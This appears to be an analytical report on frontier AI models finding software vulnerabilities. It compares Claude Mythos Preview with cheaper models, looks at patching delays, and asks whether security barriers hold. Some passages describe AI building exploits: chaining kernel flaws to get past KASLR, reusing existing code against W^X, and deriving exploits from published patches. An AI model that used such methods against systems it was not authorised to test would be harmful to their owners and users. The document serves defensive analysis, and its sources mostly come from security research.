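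AI agents now also enter capture-the-flag contests, where people solve security puzzles to find hidden text. In the most common format, the puzzles are fixed and nobody fights back. By mid-2026, frontier agents could reliably solve many kinds of puzzle in live events, according to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026). The agents still had trouble with new mathematical cryptography, logic invented for a single puzzle, and flaws that depend on the exact timing of two operations.

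## Whether weaker models find the flaws that stronger models find

Contest organisers have a list of the flaws they planted, but nobody has one for real software. A defender whose model finds nothing therefore can't tell whether the code is sound or the model missed something. If an attacker's model finds a flaw in the manufacturer's login portal that the defenders' model missed, the portal stays open to attack and the defenders have no sign that it is.

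Most of the evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic presented in April 2026 as a major advance over earlier models. Some security companies replied that much cheaper models could find the same flaws, and others tested that claim.

### Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days in a few weeks. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a prompt, about a paragraph long, asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws, and produced either a bug report or a statement that it had found nothing.

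Each copy of the model was given a different file so that the copies wouldn't report the same bug hundreds of times. The model first ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain flaws, and the copies started with the top-ranked ones. A final copy checked the reports and threw out trivial ones. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, a free operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000 in total. They found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

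Anthropic also compared Mythos with weaker models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, giving each model one try at each. It graded the crashes from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program. Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest grades and one at grade 3. Mythos caused 595 in the two lowest grades, a handful at grades 3 and 4, and ten at grade 5. Its total was a little more than twice that of either weaker model, but its lead was much larger on severe crashes. This is the closest to a controlled comparison that Anthropic has published, though it doesn't show whether Mythos also caused the crashes that the weaker models caused.

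Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic was keeping the details private. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, says that Mythos had reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be as serious as Mythos had rated them.

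VulnCheck, a security company, later questioned Anthropic's accuracy figure. Five months into the project, it counted 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's public ledger, and more that were withdrawn or duplicates. But a duplicate is usually a real flaw that somebody else reported first, so it doesn't count against accuracy. If many of the findings were duplicates, other people's tools were finding the same flaws as Mythos. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and criticises Anthropic for withholding its data.

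### What Mozilla found in Firefox

Anthropic says its partners together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month, and several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. One partner, Cloudflare, reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. These results show that a strong model finds many flaws, but not how many a weaker one would have found in the same code with the same effort.

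Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a weaker model, Opus 4.6, and then a stronger one, Mythos, to find flaws in it. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 flaws in Firefox 148, and that Mythos found 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. An attacker would usually still have to combine several such flaws to take over the browser.

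The twelvefold increase probably overstates the difference between the models. Between the two releases, Mozilla's engineers built their own harness on top of their fuzzing systems, and they credit both the harness and the better model for the results. They first ran this harness with Opus 4.6, which also found many unknown flaws, including some that required complex reasoning about how parts of the browser interact. Mozilla hasn't published how many flaws Opus 4.6 found when searching the same code with the same harness for as long as Mythos did.

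Other methods were still finding flaws. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them. Besides the 271 found with Mythos, Mozilla's staff found another 111, which Mozilla divides roughly equally among bugs found with Mythos but fixed in other releases, bugs found with other models, and bugs found with older techniques such as fuzzing. Other models therefore found about 37 bugs in Mythos's most productive month, though Mythos might have found those too if it had searched first.

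According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*, Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found all 271 vulnerabilities. They were new examples of familiar kinds of mistake, which makes it more plausible that a weaker model could recognise them, although recognising a flaw is only part of finding it.

### Recognising a flaw in isolated code

AISLE, Stanislav Fort's company, tested whether small or cheap models could recognise flaws that Anthropic had publicised, without having to locate the code first. Its researchers cut out the function containing each flaw and showed it to the models in a single request, with no tools and some explanation of the context.

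One flaw was in a function in FreeBSD, another free operating system. The function copies part of a network message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it fits. Fort reports that all eight models spotted this, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

The models differed far more on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. OpenBSD compares two positions in a stream of data by subtracting one from the other. If the positions are extremely far apart, the result overflows, and a number can test as both below one limit and above a higher one. The system then follows a path through the code that should be impossible, and crashes. Fort gave GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model, an A+ for explaining the whole sequence. Kimi K2 got an A-, and the other six models ranged from B+ to F.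 The F went to Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the FreeBSD flaw but labeled this code robust.

After AISLE published its results, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the corrected FreeBSD function. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. All six found the flaw in the original in every run, but only GPT-OSS-120b labeled the corrected version safe every time. Qwen3 32B did so in two runs and Codestral in one, while the other three flagged the safe code in every run.

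This makes the eight-out-of-eight result much less impressive, since a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored just as well. Most of the models correctly worked out how much space the function had left, so they weren't just guessing. But a defender relying on their verdicts couldn't have told the flawed function from the repaired one.

Fort acknowledges most of these limits. He describes the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve searching on their own, and says the prompts often contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider numbers wrapping around. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for citing AISLE's test as proof of much more than AISLE had claimed. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* argues that public models can reproduce representative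 Mythos findings or at least make headway on them.

### Searching without knowing where the flaw is

Showing a model the flawed function spares it the work of searching the code. In a real search, the model has to do that work, and its false alarms add up. If a program had 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model that flagged all ten but also 10% of the sound functions would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and someone would have to sort the real flaws from the rest. Some flaws are also impossible to recognize without seeing several distant parts of the code.

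A good harness reduces both problems. It can use ordinary tools to pick out suspicious functions, then make the model prove each claim by crashing the program. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found this way, and Carlini and colleagues say all of them were real. Fort thinks his test is fairer than it looks because a harness would normally give the model small pieces of code anyway. But requiring a crash works best for memory errors, and a harness that narrows the search can leave out the function containing the flaw.

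Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test closer to how Anthropic had used Mythos. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the flaw without describing it to them. The models were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Each model had eight tries per flaw. Semgrep then repeated the test with only the relevant function.

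| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, whole file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The table generously counts every run in which the model named the right function at all, though the model usually put another bug first. Qwen 3.6-plus named the right OpenBSD function as its main finding only once, and GPT-5.4 did the same for FreeBSD twice. No model fully explained either flaw when given the whole file.

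The models did much better when given only the function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw and part of its mechanism in all eight tries. Opus 4.6 gave a complete explanation of the OpenBSD flaw once and most of the explanation seven times. DeepSeek R1 described the OpenBSD flaw correctly in one try but then concluded that the code was safe. These models could explain most of what Mythos had found, but usually didn't find it themselves.

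Semgrep did not run Mythos under the same conditions, so the test doesn't show how often Mythos would have succeeded in eight tries. Anthropic needed about a thousand runs across OpenBSD, and the old flaw was the most serious one it found. The choice of flaws also favours Mythos, because AISLE and Semgrep both tested only flaws that Mythos had found and Anthropic had chosen to publicise. Neither test could include flaws that Mythos missed but another model would have caught.

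### A test on flaws that Mythos did not choose

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) partly avoided this problem in August. It used 144 access-control flaws in four codebases, the kind that let a customer see someone else's order by changing the order number. Human reviewers confirmed all of them.

A ranking by general ability would have predicted poorly how many of the 144 flaws each model found. Mythos found 20, or 13.9%, which put it 15th of 17 models and settings. Claude Opus 5 came first with 38.2%, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 found 16.0% for $4.29 a run. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the two models that were cheaper to run found more than the most expensive one.

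Semgrep admits that the comparison is unfair to Mythos in some ways. Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's own scanning product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, while the other models got a standard prompt. Semgrep also scored Mythos with an AI judge and the others by fixed matching rules. In another comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many of the flaws with its best harness as with its worst. That gap was larger than the gap between the best and worst models using the standard prompt. Semgrep sells a harness and so has a reason to emphasise this, as AISLE does. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the model's capability is the main factor in which flaws a defender finds.

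### curl after many searches

AI tools have searched curl, the data-transfer tool, more thoroughly than almost any other program. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, says that AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, including perhaps a dozen confirmed vulnerabilities. In May 2026, after these fixes, someone with access to Mythos scanned the code for him. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* that the report covered 178,000 lines and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team judged three to be false alarms, one an ordinary bug, and one a low-severity vulnerability.

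Stenberg concluded that Mythos might be a little better than earlier tools, but not by enough to matter much. He acknowledges that the earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs. The result also comes from a single scan whose prompts he didn't choose. A comparable search in June was about as productive. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* says that a Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues, of which the team confirmed one as a vulnerability.

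Curl still had many flaws, and its next release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities. AISLE (2026) says it found six of them. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty too. Fort (2026) writes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE then ran its own system and submitted 29 reports. Within days the curl team had accepted six as vulnerabilities, all low severity.

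Fort presents this as a six-to-zero win, which overstates AISLE's advantage because the curl team had already fixed what the other tools had found earlier. He also doesn't say which models AISLE's system used, so the result doesn't show that a weaker model beat a stronger one. But it does show that the code still had flaws even though Mythos listed none. In early October, Stenberg had 22 more vulnerabilities waiting for the following release, including curl's first high-severity one since 2023.

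In November, Anthropic's service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Anthropic doesn't say which model the service uses. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl team confirmed five, all low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. One report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. By then the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and no single tool had found most of them in one search.

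### Why overlap matters as well as capability

Attackers can use only the flaws they find, so a defender's security depends on how many of those flaws it has already found and fixed. That number reflects both how good each side is at finding flaws and how much their findings overlap.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of the search for zero-days, if the attacker and the defender each find 90 of 100 flaws and their misses are independent, the attacker is left with 9 that the defender missed. If the defender instead used three weaker AI models that each find 60% of the flaws, and their misses were also independent, the attacker would be left with about 6, because the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%.

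| Defender's search | Flaws the defender finds | Attacker's flaws left open |
|---|---|---|
| Equal model, independent misses | 90 | 9 |
| Equal model that finds the same flaws as the attacker | 90 | 0 |
| One weaker model, independent misses | 60 | 36 |
| Three weaker models, independent misses | about 94 | about 6 |
| Three weaker models that all find the same 60 | 60 | 36 |

A model as capable as the attacker's can therefore leave more flaws open than three weaker ones, and two equally capable models can leave different numbers open. Capability still limits how many of the attacker's flaws a defender can close. A defender who finds only 60 flaws must leave at least 30 of the attacker's 90 open, even if the attacker also found all 60.

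The good result for the three weaker models depends heavily on their misses being independent, and they probably aren't, because some flaws are hard for every model. A moderate difference in difficulty is enough to put the equal model ahead again. Suppose that 50 of the 100 flaws are easy and 50 are hard, and that the attacker finds all the easy ones and 40 of the hard ones. Each weaker model finds 90% of the easy flaws and 30% of the hard ones, so it still finds 60% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, the three weaker models together miss about 14 of the flaws the attacker finds, while a defender with a model equal to the attacker's misses about 8.

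### Whether misses are independent

The evidence suggests that different models' misses are partly independent. In Semgrep's whole-file test, Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6-plus had nearly opposite results on the two flaws, so a defender using both would have seen the right function named in each case. Running one of them again would have helped much less, since Opus 4.6 failed on the OpenBSD file eight times in a row and would probably have failed a ninth time. Anthropic gives each copy of Mythos its own file, which also suggests that copies of one model tend to find the same things. A defender with a fixed budget may therefore do better to run several different models than to run one model many times.

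But two flaws are very little evidence, and other results show that different models struggle with some of the same flaws. All eight of AISLE's models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, but only one fully explained the OpenBSD one. In the AI Cyber Challenge, seven systems with very different designs all missed the same nine planted flaws. The results from curl are mixed. New tools kept finding flaws that others had missed, but Stenberg expected more duplicates than usual when his team started accepting vulnerability reports again after a month's break in July, because researchers had been searching the same code during the break.

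Semgrep's published totals for its 144 access-control flaws don't show which flaws each model found. A list for each model could give a much better answer, because it would show how many flaws the cheaper models missed that Opus 5 found, and how many of those flaws a combination of two or three cheaper models would have found. If the cheaper models kept missing the same ones, defenders would have a good reason to want a stronger model.

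Overlap also gives defenders a reason to want the attacker's own model, even if another model is equally capable. A company that mostly worries about criminals with open-weight models can run those models on its own code first, at little cost, and is likely to find many of the same flaws. It would have to run them more than once, since results vary between runs and the attacker may have a better harness. In October 2026, Anthropic opened Claude Mythos 5.1 to a wider group of vetted security professionals. If nobody else can get the attacker's model, a defender can still use several different models, but can't check which flaws they all missed that the attacker's model would find.

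## Whether model capability or the speed of patching sets the limit

Finding a flaw in the manufacturer's login portal protects nobody until the portal's maker fixes it and the manufacturer installs the fix. If that takes months, a model that finds more flaws may only add to the backlog of flaws waiting to be patched.

### From discovery to installation

Murphy and Stone describe how a software flaw usually gets fixed. Someone finds the flaw and reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker confirms it, decides how urgent it is, writes a patch, and checks that the patch doesn't break anything. The maker then releases the patch with a public notice that lists the affected versions and briefly describes the problem, usually as an entry in the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Every organisation that uses the software must then check whether its version is affected, test the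 patch with its own systems, and find a time to install it.

AI has shortened some of these steps much more than others, and discovery the most. Confirming a flaw still often takes human review, which Anthropic says limits how fast it can report flaws to maintainers. The AI Cyber Challenge showed that AI can write a patch very quickly, but someone still has to check that the patch is right.

Slow patch-writing wasn't the main problem even before these models. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, said vendors met its 90-day deadline for 96.9% of the flaws it reported, counting an extension for some serious ones (cited in Murphy and Stone).

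Installation has changed least, and sometimes other companies must release their own updates after the original fix. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers steal sensitive data from servers. The fix was simple, but makers of firewalls and industrial control systems had built OpenSSL into their products, so each had to rebuild, test and release an update before its customers could install anything. This took weeks, and customers whose supplier had gone out of business never got an update.

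### What a published fix gives away

A patch shows attackers where to look for the flaw it fixes. Anyone who compares the old and new versions of a program can see which lines changed. If the new version checks the length of a message before copying it, the old version probably didn't. With open-source software, the change may be visible before the finished update reaches users.

Turning that clue into a working exploit used to take skill and time, so many attacks began only after a researcher had published a demonstration. Murphy and Stone argue that this delay is disappearing. They describe a researcher who asked GPT-4 to analyse the patches for a flaw in a remote-login library and produce an exploit. One of the two authors exploited several serious known flaws within hours, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the flaws' public descriptions and the code's change history.

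Those models are far weaker than the open-weight models anyone can now download. An attacker who works from published fixes therefore doesn't need a frontier model, and restricting access to frontier models won't do much to protect companies that patch slowly.

A patch can also point attackers to similar mistakes nearby. In July 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software for organisations. Within days Chinese state hackers were exploiting a related flaw that the patch didn't cover, so installing the patch promptly wouldn't have stopped them.

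### An example in days

Suppose the portal's maker takes 10 days to write a fix, the manufacturer takes another 60 to install it, and an exploit appears one day after the fix is published. The manufacturer is exposed to that exploit for 59 days. The table counts days from when the portal's maker learns of the flaw, and its last column assumes that attackers already had an exploit on that day.

| | Fix published | Exploit appears | Fix installed | Days exposed | Days exposed if attackers already had an exploit |
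|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | Day 10 | Day 11 | Day 70 | 59 | 70 |
| Fix written in 1 day | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 61 | 59 | 61 |
| Fix installed in 7 days | Day 10 | Day 11 | Day 17 | 6 | 17 |
| Both | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 8 | 6 | 8 |

Writing the fix in one day instead of ten doesn't reduce the exposure after publication, because the exploit also arrives nine days earlier. Installing the fix in seven days cuts that exposure to six days. If attackers already know about the flaw, writing the fix faster does help, but installing it faster still helps much more.

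The attacker's capability also matters less when installation is slow. If AI cuts the time to build an exploit from 30 days to one, the exposure in the original case rises from 30 days to 59. Cutting that time further, from a day to an hour, adds less than one day. But for a company that installs patches within two days, the cut from a day to an hour nearly doubles the exposure. The companies that patch fastest therefore have the most reason to worry about further improvements in the attacker's AI.

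### Exploitation and installation times in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit a new flaw vary widely, partly because researchers measure from different starting points. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, puts the average time to exploit in 2025 at minus seven days. The figure is negative because attackers often exploited a flaw before its maker had released a patch. The average was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

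VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws for which VulnCheck first saw evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23.43% of them on or before the day their CVE entries were published, down from 28.93% in 2025. But VulnCheck also reports that the median time from CVE publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

A company can't use these figures to set a safe deadline for patching. They leave out flaws that nobody exploited, and they record only the first known attack on anyone, while most companies aren't the first victim. The figures do suggest that for about a quarter of exploited flaws, patching came too late for the earliest victims, so a model better at finding flaws might have helped. For the rest, defenders seem to have had at least some time to act on a published warning.

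Fast patching can also help with flaws in the first group. Help Net Security describes a SharePoint flaw that at least two groups of attackers exploited before Microsoft's patch and three more exploited afterwards. A company could have avoided the later groups' attacks by installing the patch quickly.

Most organisations don't install patches quickly. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports on Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which covers the year to October 2025. The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The study also found that a sample of more than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US cyber agency CISA lists as known to be exploited, compared with 38% a year earlier.

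Some of the data came from Qualys, which sells vulnerability-management tools. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35% of Qualys's recorded cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. The median time from detecting a case to closing it stayed at 9 days. That is much shorter than Verizon's 43 days, probably because Qualys counts each affected machine separately, while a flaw isn't fully patched until an organisation has fixed every affected machine.

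Defenders closed more cases than in any earlier year, but the total number of cases had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Verizon suggests that the data may reveal a "speed of light" for patching, a fixed limit that depends on human review, scheduled maintenance and approvals. That comparison is too strong. Patching performance improved until 2024 and then worsened as the number of cases grew, which looks more like a shortage of capacity, and Abbasi himself says that a minority of organisations consistently do better.

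It's also unclear how much AI contributed to the problem in 2025. Exploited flaws started 31% of the breaches in Verizon's study and were the most common way in for the first time. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that AI is shrinking the time defenders have from months to hours. But according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, the researchers thought the increase in exploitation had more to do with organisations falling behind on patches. Kutscher likewise doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. All this evidence predates Mythos, so it shows how slow patching was before the newest models arrived but not how organisations have coped since.

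### Flaws reported through Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing shows what happens when the discovery of flaws speeds up but the other steps don't. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched 629, or about 12%. A mailing-list post hosted by Openwall (2026) preserves the totals for 22 May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596.

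The share of reported flaws with a patch had therefore doubled, but the number without one had grown from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those months Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Anthropic had not yet reported about 4,000 more findings that outside firms had confirmed, though some duplicated flaws that other people had already reported. "Patched" here means only that the maintainer has released a fix, so users may still be running the old version.

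These counts need some caution. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, about twice as many as its detailed ledger. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, which may explain part of the gap. Some of the backlog is also less urgent than Claude's severity ratings suggest. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe.

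Many maintainers are volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches. The serious flaws that Mythos found took two weeks on average to patch. Companies working on their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

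That was over twenty times as many patches as open-source maintainers had released by then for the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The comparison is loose, because the two sets of flaws may differ in severity and Anthropic doesn't give the number of customers. But it's plausible, as Anthropic suggests, that the customers' ability to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer mattered more than having the strongest model.

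Finding vulnerabilities faster also leaves customers with more fixes to install. Microsoft's monthly security update fixed a record 206 vulnerabilities in June 2026, then 622 in July, according to CyberScoop.

So far the growing number of known flaws hasn't produced a matching rise in attacks. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. But in the second quarter of 2026, when twice as many serious flaws were disclosed as a year earlier, it counted 40 exploited ones, down from 45. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only 14 of 1,061 published flaws found with AI tools. Garrity, who works there, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* that frontier models currently seem more likely to help defenders than attackers.

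This is encouraging, but Glasswing began only in April, and the thousands of unpatched flaws remain available to anyone whose model can find them. If open-weight models match Mythos before maintainers patch these flaws, defenders will lose much of the head start that Glasswing gave them.

### Organisations with old software and few security staff

Murphy and Stone argue that many defenders don't respond to a growing threat, though the debate about whether AI favours attackers or defenders usually assumes they do. They call these defenders "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have few security staff, and install patches late. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication.

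Such organisations have often escaped attack because skilled criminals are scarce and have better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that protection. An attacker who can hand most of the work to an AI can attack companies that were never worth a person's time, and less skilled people can attempt attacks. AI may also make attackers harder to identify, which would weaken the threat of arrest. These companies would then face more attacks while exploits for known flaws also appear sooner.

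The WannaCry ransomware, which spread around the world in 2017, shows how much damage late patching can do. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but WannaCry still infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses.

The American credit agency Equifax lost the records of about 148 million people in the same year. It began patching a flaw in a web framework within days of its announcement, but missed one old application because it relied on employees to remember where the software was running. Attackers got in two months later, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice. An earlier audit had recommended an accurate inventory and automatic patching tools, but the company hadn't acted on it. Even a simple program that kept track of the company's software might have prevented the breach.

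Healthcare may be slower to patch than most sectors. In August 2025 Jen Roberts, an official at ARPA-H, said that patching software in healthcare took 491 days on average, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. The article doesn't give a method for the figure, which predates Mythos and the models that followed. If the figure was roughly right, a hospital could have been exposed to an exploit for more than a year, whether attackers needed an hour or a month to build it.

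Murphy and Stone's proposals for these organisations are mostly about management, and none of them requires a frontier model. They recommend giving one executive the authority to approve security changes and, in rare cases, put them ahead of other business. The organisation should keep a complete catalogue of its systems, measure how long patches take to reach every machine, and consider a supplier's security record before buying. Organisations that write their own software should also use AI tools to review it, starting with whatever is exposed to the internet.

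Murphy and Stone also want governments to make it more expensive for companies to neglect security. They argue that people whose data is stolen should be able to sue a company that failed to follow reasonable practices, with a minimum standard set in law. They also want governments to subsidise or provide security audits for smaller firms, and to invest in technology that speeds up patching for everyone. They concede that small firms may not know they could be sued, or that their liability may be too small to change their behaviour. Subsidies would probably matter more for these firms. Large changes to old systems can still take years, and a company that waits for an attack before spending on security may find that every specialist is already busy.

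### Whether automation could remove the delay

Defenders can speed up patching by putting the most dangerous flaws first. In June 2026 CISA ordered federal agencies to set their patching deadlines by risk, with three days for the most dangerous flaws, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). Agencies must consider whether the system faces the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and whether a successful attack would give them control of the system. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws needed fixing within three days, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop.

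This makes the task much more manageable, but it relies on predicting which flaws attackers will use. Attackers have ignored most flaws partly because exploiting them took too much work. If AI greatly reduces that work, some of the 60% may become urgent.

Hosted services go further by taking installation away from the customer. If the manufacturer used a portal run by its supplier, the supplier could install a fix once for all its customers. Murphy and Stone say that such suppliers patch much faster than customers who run their own copies. But the manufacturer would then depend heavily on the supplier's security. Kutscher describes attackers who broke into providers of hosted software, stole keys, and used them to enter customers' systems. Moving a weak company's software to a competent provider would probably still make the company safer, but one successful attack on the provider could expose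 all its customers.

Automatic updates can remove most of the delay for software on a company's own machines. They work well on phones and office laptops, where an interruption does little harm. An update can break something, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024, but a company can limit the damage by updating a few machines first and the rest a day or two later. In the earlier example, finishing the installation within two days would leave the machines exposed for only one day.

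The update may also be malicious. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) notes that attackers have used the Shai-Hulud malware to compromise major open-source packages. A company that installs every new version immediately would install the malicious ones too. A short wait gives others time to notice the malware. Companies could install urgent security fixes immediately and delay ordinary updates, although a careful attacker might disguise a malicious update as a security fix.

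AI agents could take over more of the work by checking which machines need a patch, testing it, installing it and undoing it if something fails. Abbasi argues that only autonomous repair of this kind can close the gap. His company has an interest in saying so, but hiring a few more people won't be enough if current staff can't keep up with 527 million cases.

An AI agent that installs patches would need permission to change live systems. NCSC New Zealand advises organisations that use AI to find vulnerabilities to give it only the access it needs, ideally in a test environment, but a patching agent can't be confined to one. It would also be a valuable target, since anyone who controlled it could change every machine it maintained.

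A better model would make such an agent more useful, particularly if it could detect subtle damage caused by a patch. How capable the model must be depends on how complicated the company's systems are and how easily the company can undo a mistake. If an attacker's model gets better at building exploits, the company has less time to install patches, but its agent may not need a better model.

Some equipment will stay unpatched however good the AI agent is. *Cybersecurity's Bottleneck*, an opinion piece by a security architect who has worked on a factory floor, gives examples such as a controller whose maker closed in 2014, a device that would lose its safety certification if anyone changed its software, and a water-pumping station that can't go offline during a heat wave. AI that finds more flaws in these machines only lengthens the list of problems their operators can't fix, so the operators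 have to rely on isolation and other barriers to keep attackers away.

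## Whether security barriers hold against frontier models

Operators who can't patch a pump controller might move it to a little-known network segment or disconnect it from every network. A patient intruder could eventually find the segment, but no amount of patience would let them reach the disconnected controller over a network. Someone could still connect an infected laptop to it in person.

Most security barriers resemble one of two types. A laborious barrier makes an attack slow or expensive but leaves a way through, while an impassable barrier leaves no way through if people have built and configured it correctly. Frontier models have greatly weakened laborious barriers, which relied partly on attackers losing patience, and defenders can't restore that protection. The models have also found mistakes in barriers that engineers meant to be impassable, but that is a separate problem because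 defenders can correct the mistakes.

### Laborious and impassable barriers

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Carlini and colleagues expected considerably weaker protection from defences that make exploitation "tedious, rather than impossible", because models working at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They thought "hard barriers" would remain important and gave two examples from operating systems.

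Two examples of security barriers are W^X and KASLR. W^X is a rule that a piece of memory can be writable or executable but never both, so an attacker who writes instructions into memory can't run them. KASLR puts the kernel (the core of the operating system) at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know where to aim.

Neither KASLR nor W^X is as hard a barrier as the label suggests. KASLR, like a password, protects a system only while it stays secret. The same post describes Mythos getting past it by using one flaw to read the kernel's location and another to write there. In another case, Mythos didn't need the first kind of flaw, because the kernel deliberately revealed an address to ordinary programs. W^X stops attackers from running new instructions, but they can sometimes run instructions already in memory in a different order, an old technique that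 Mythos used against FreeBSD.

So even an impassable barrier blocks only particular actions. The manufacturer's file server can refuse every request from the login portal's account and still give the records to an attacker who has stolen another login. Defenders who call a barrier hard should be able to say exactly which actions it prevents.

Anthropic's distinction also leaves out barriers that take skill to pass. A weak model might fail at such a barrier a thousand times, while a better one gets through on its first attempt. These barriers are easy to mistake for impassable ones because every attacker so far has failed.

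### Why cheap labour weakens laborious barriers most

Security barriers that make attacks laborious used to work because they took up the time of skilled attackers, who were scarce. Simple programs could already do repetitive work that needed no judgement, such as trying a million passwords. Models can now also do much of the work that does need judgement, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out why an exploit crashed, and adjusting it.

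Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel. It picked out 40 that looked exploitable, then tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half succeeded. Anthropic published two of the exploits. One took half a day and cost less than $1,000, and the other took less than a day and cost under $2,000. In other work, Mythos took hours to write exploits that professional testers said would have taken them weeks.

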